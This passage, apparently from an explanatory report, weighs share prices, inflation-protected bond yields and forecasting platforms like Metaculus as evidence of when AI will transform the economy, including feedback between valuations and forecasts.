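| Share price of a listed lab | weak over days, possibly strong over years | how news affects that lab's expected profits |
| Yields on inflation-protected government bonds | weak | whether investors expect AI to affect the whole economy |
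| Forecasting platforms | indirect, through investors and policymakers | when AI will reach a specific milestone |

Bond yields are better evidence than lab valuations of whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. Yields on inflation-protected bonds are more useful than those on ordinary bonds, since AI could also change inflation. But yields are weak evidence of when AI will change the economy, because economists don't yet agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower them.

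Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, meaning that it is consistent and independent, not that it accurately predicts dates. The rating seems too generous on independence. They themselves warn that the companies spending the most on AI also make the boldest predictions about it, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other.

### Forecasting platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus have an advantage over prices because their questions are directly about AI. A question can specify a test and a date, so the answer doesn't depend on which company profits or how investors feel about risk. The Metaculus community's predictions on closed questions have also been well calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Between 2020 and early 2026, its median date for general AI moved from about 2070 to about 2033.

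A forecasting platform with a good record on short-term questions may not be as accurate about when general AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that platforms have to define general AI narrowly enough to judge whether it has arrived, which probably makes their dates earlier than those in surveys. On prediction markets, where people bet against each other, a question that won't close for decades ties up bettors' money and attracts few of them. Someone with a large stake in an AI company could then move the odds cheaply to influence public opinion.

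Forecasters on these platforms also read news about valuations. If they take a lab's funding round as a sign of progress, their forecasts will move with its valuation. An analyst who then cites the forecasts and the valuation as separate evidence is counting some of the same enthusiasm twice. Forecasts can also influence valuations, since investors read them.

Forecasting platforms can at least ask about the feedback directly. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how a predicted date would change under different levels of investment. Forecasters could estimate when AI will reach a milestone if the labs raise half as much money as planned, and again if they raise all of it. If the two dates were close, it would suggest that forecasters consider the money relatively unimportant. A large gap would be harder to interpret, because investors might hold back when the technology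 has disappointed them. The question could avoid this problem by specifying a cause for the funding shortfall that is unrelated to AI.
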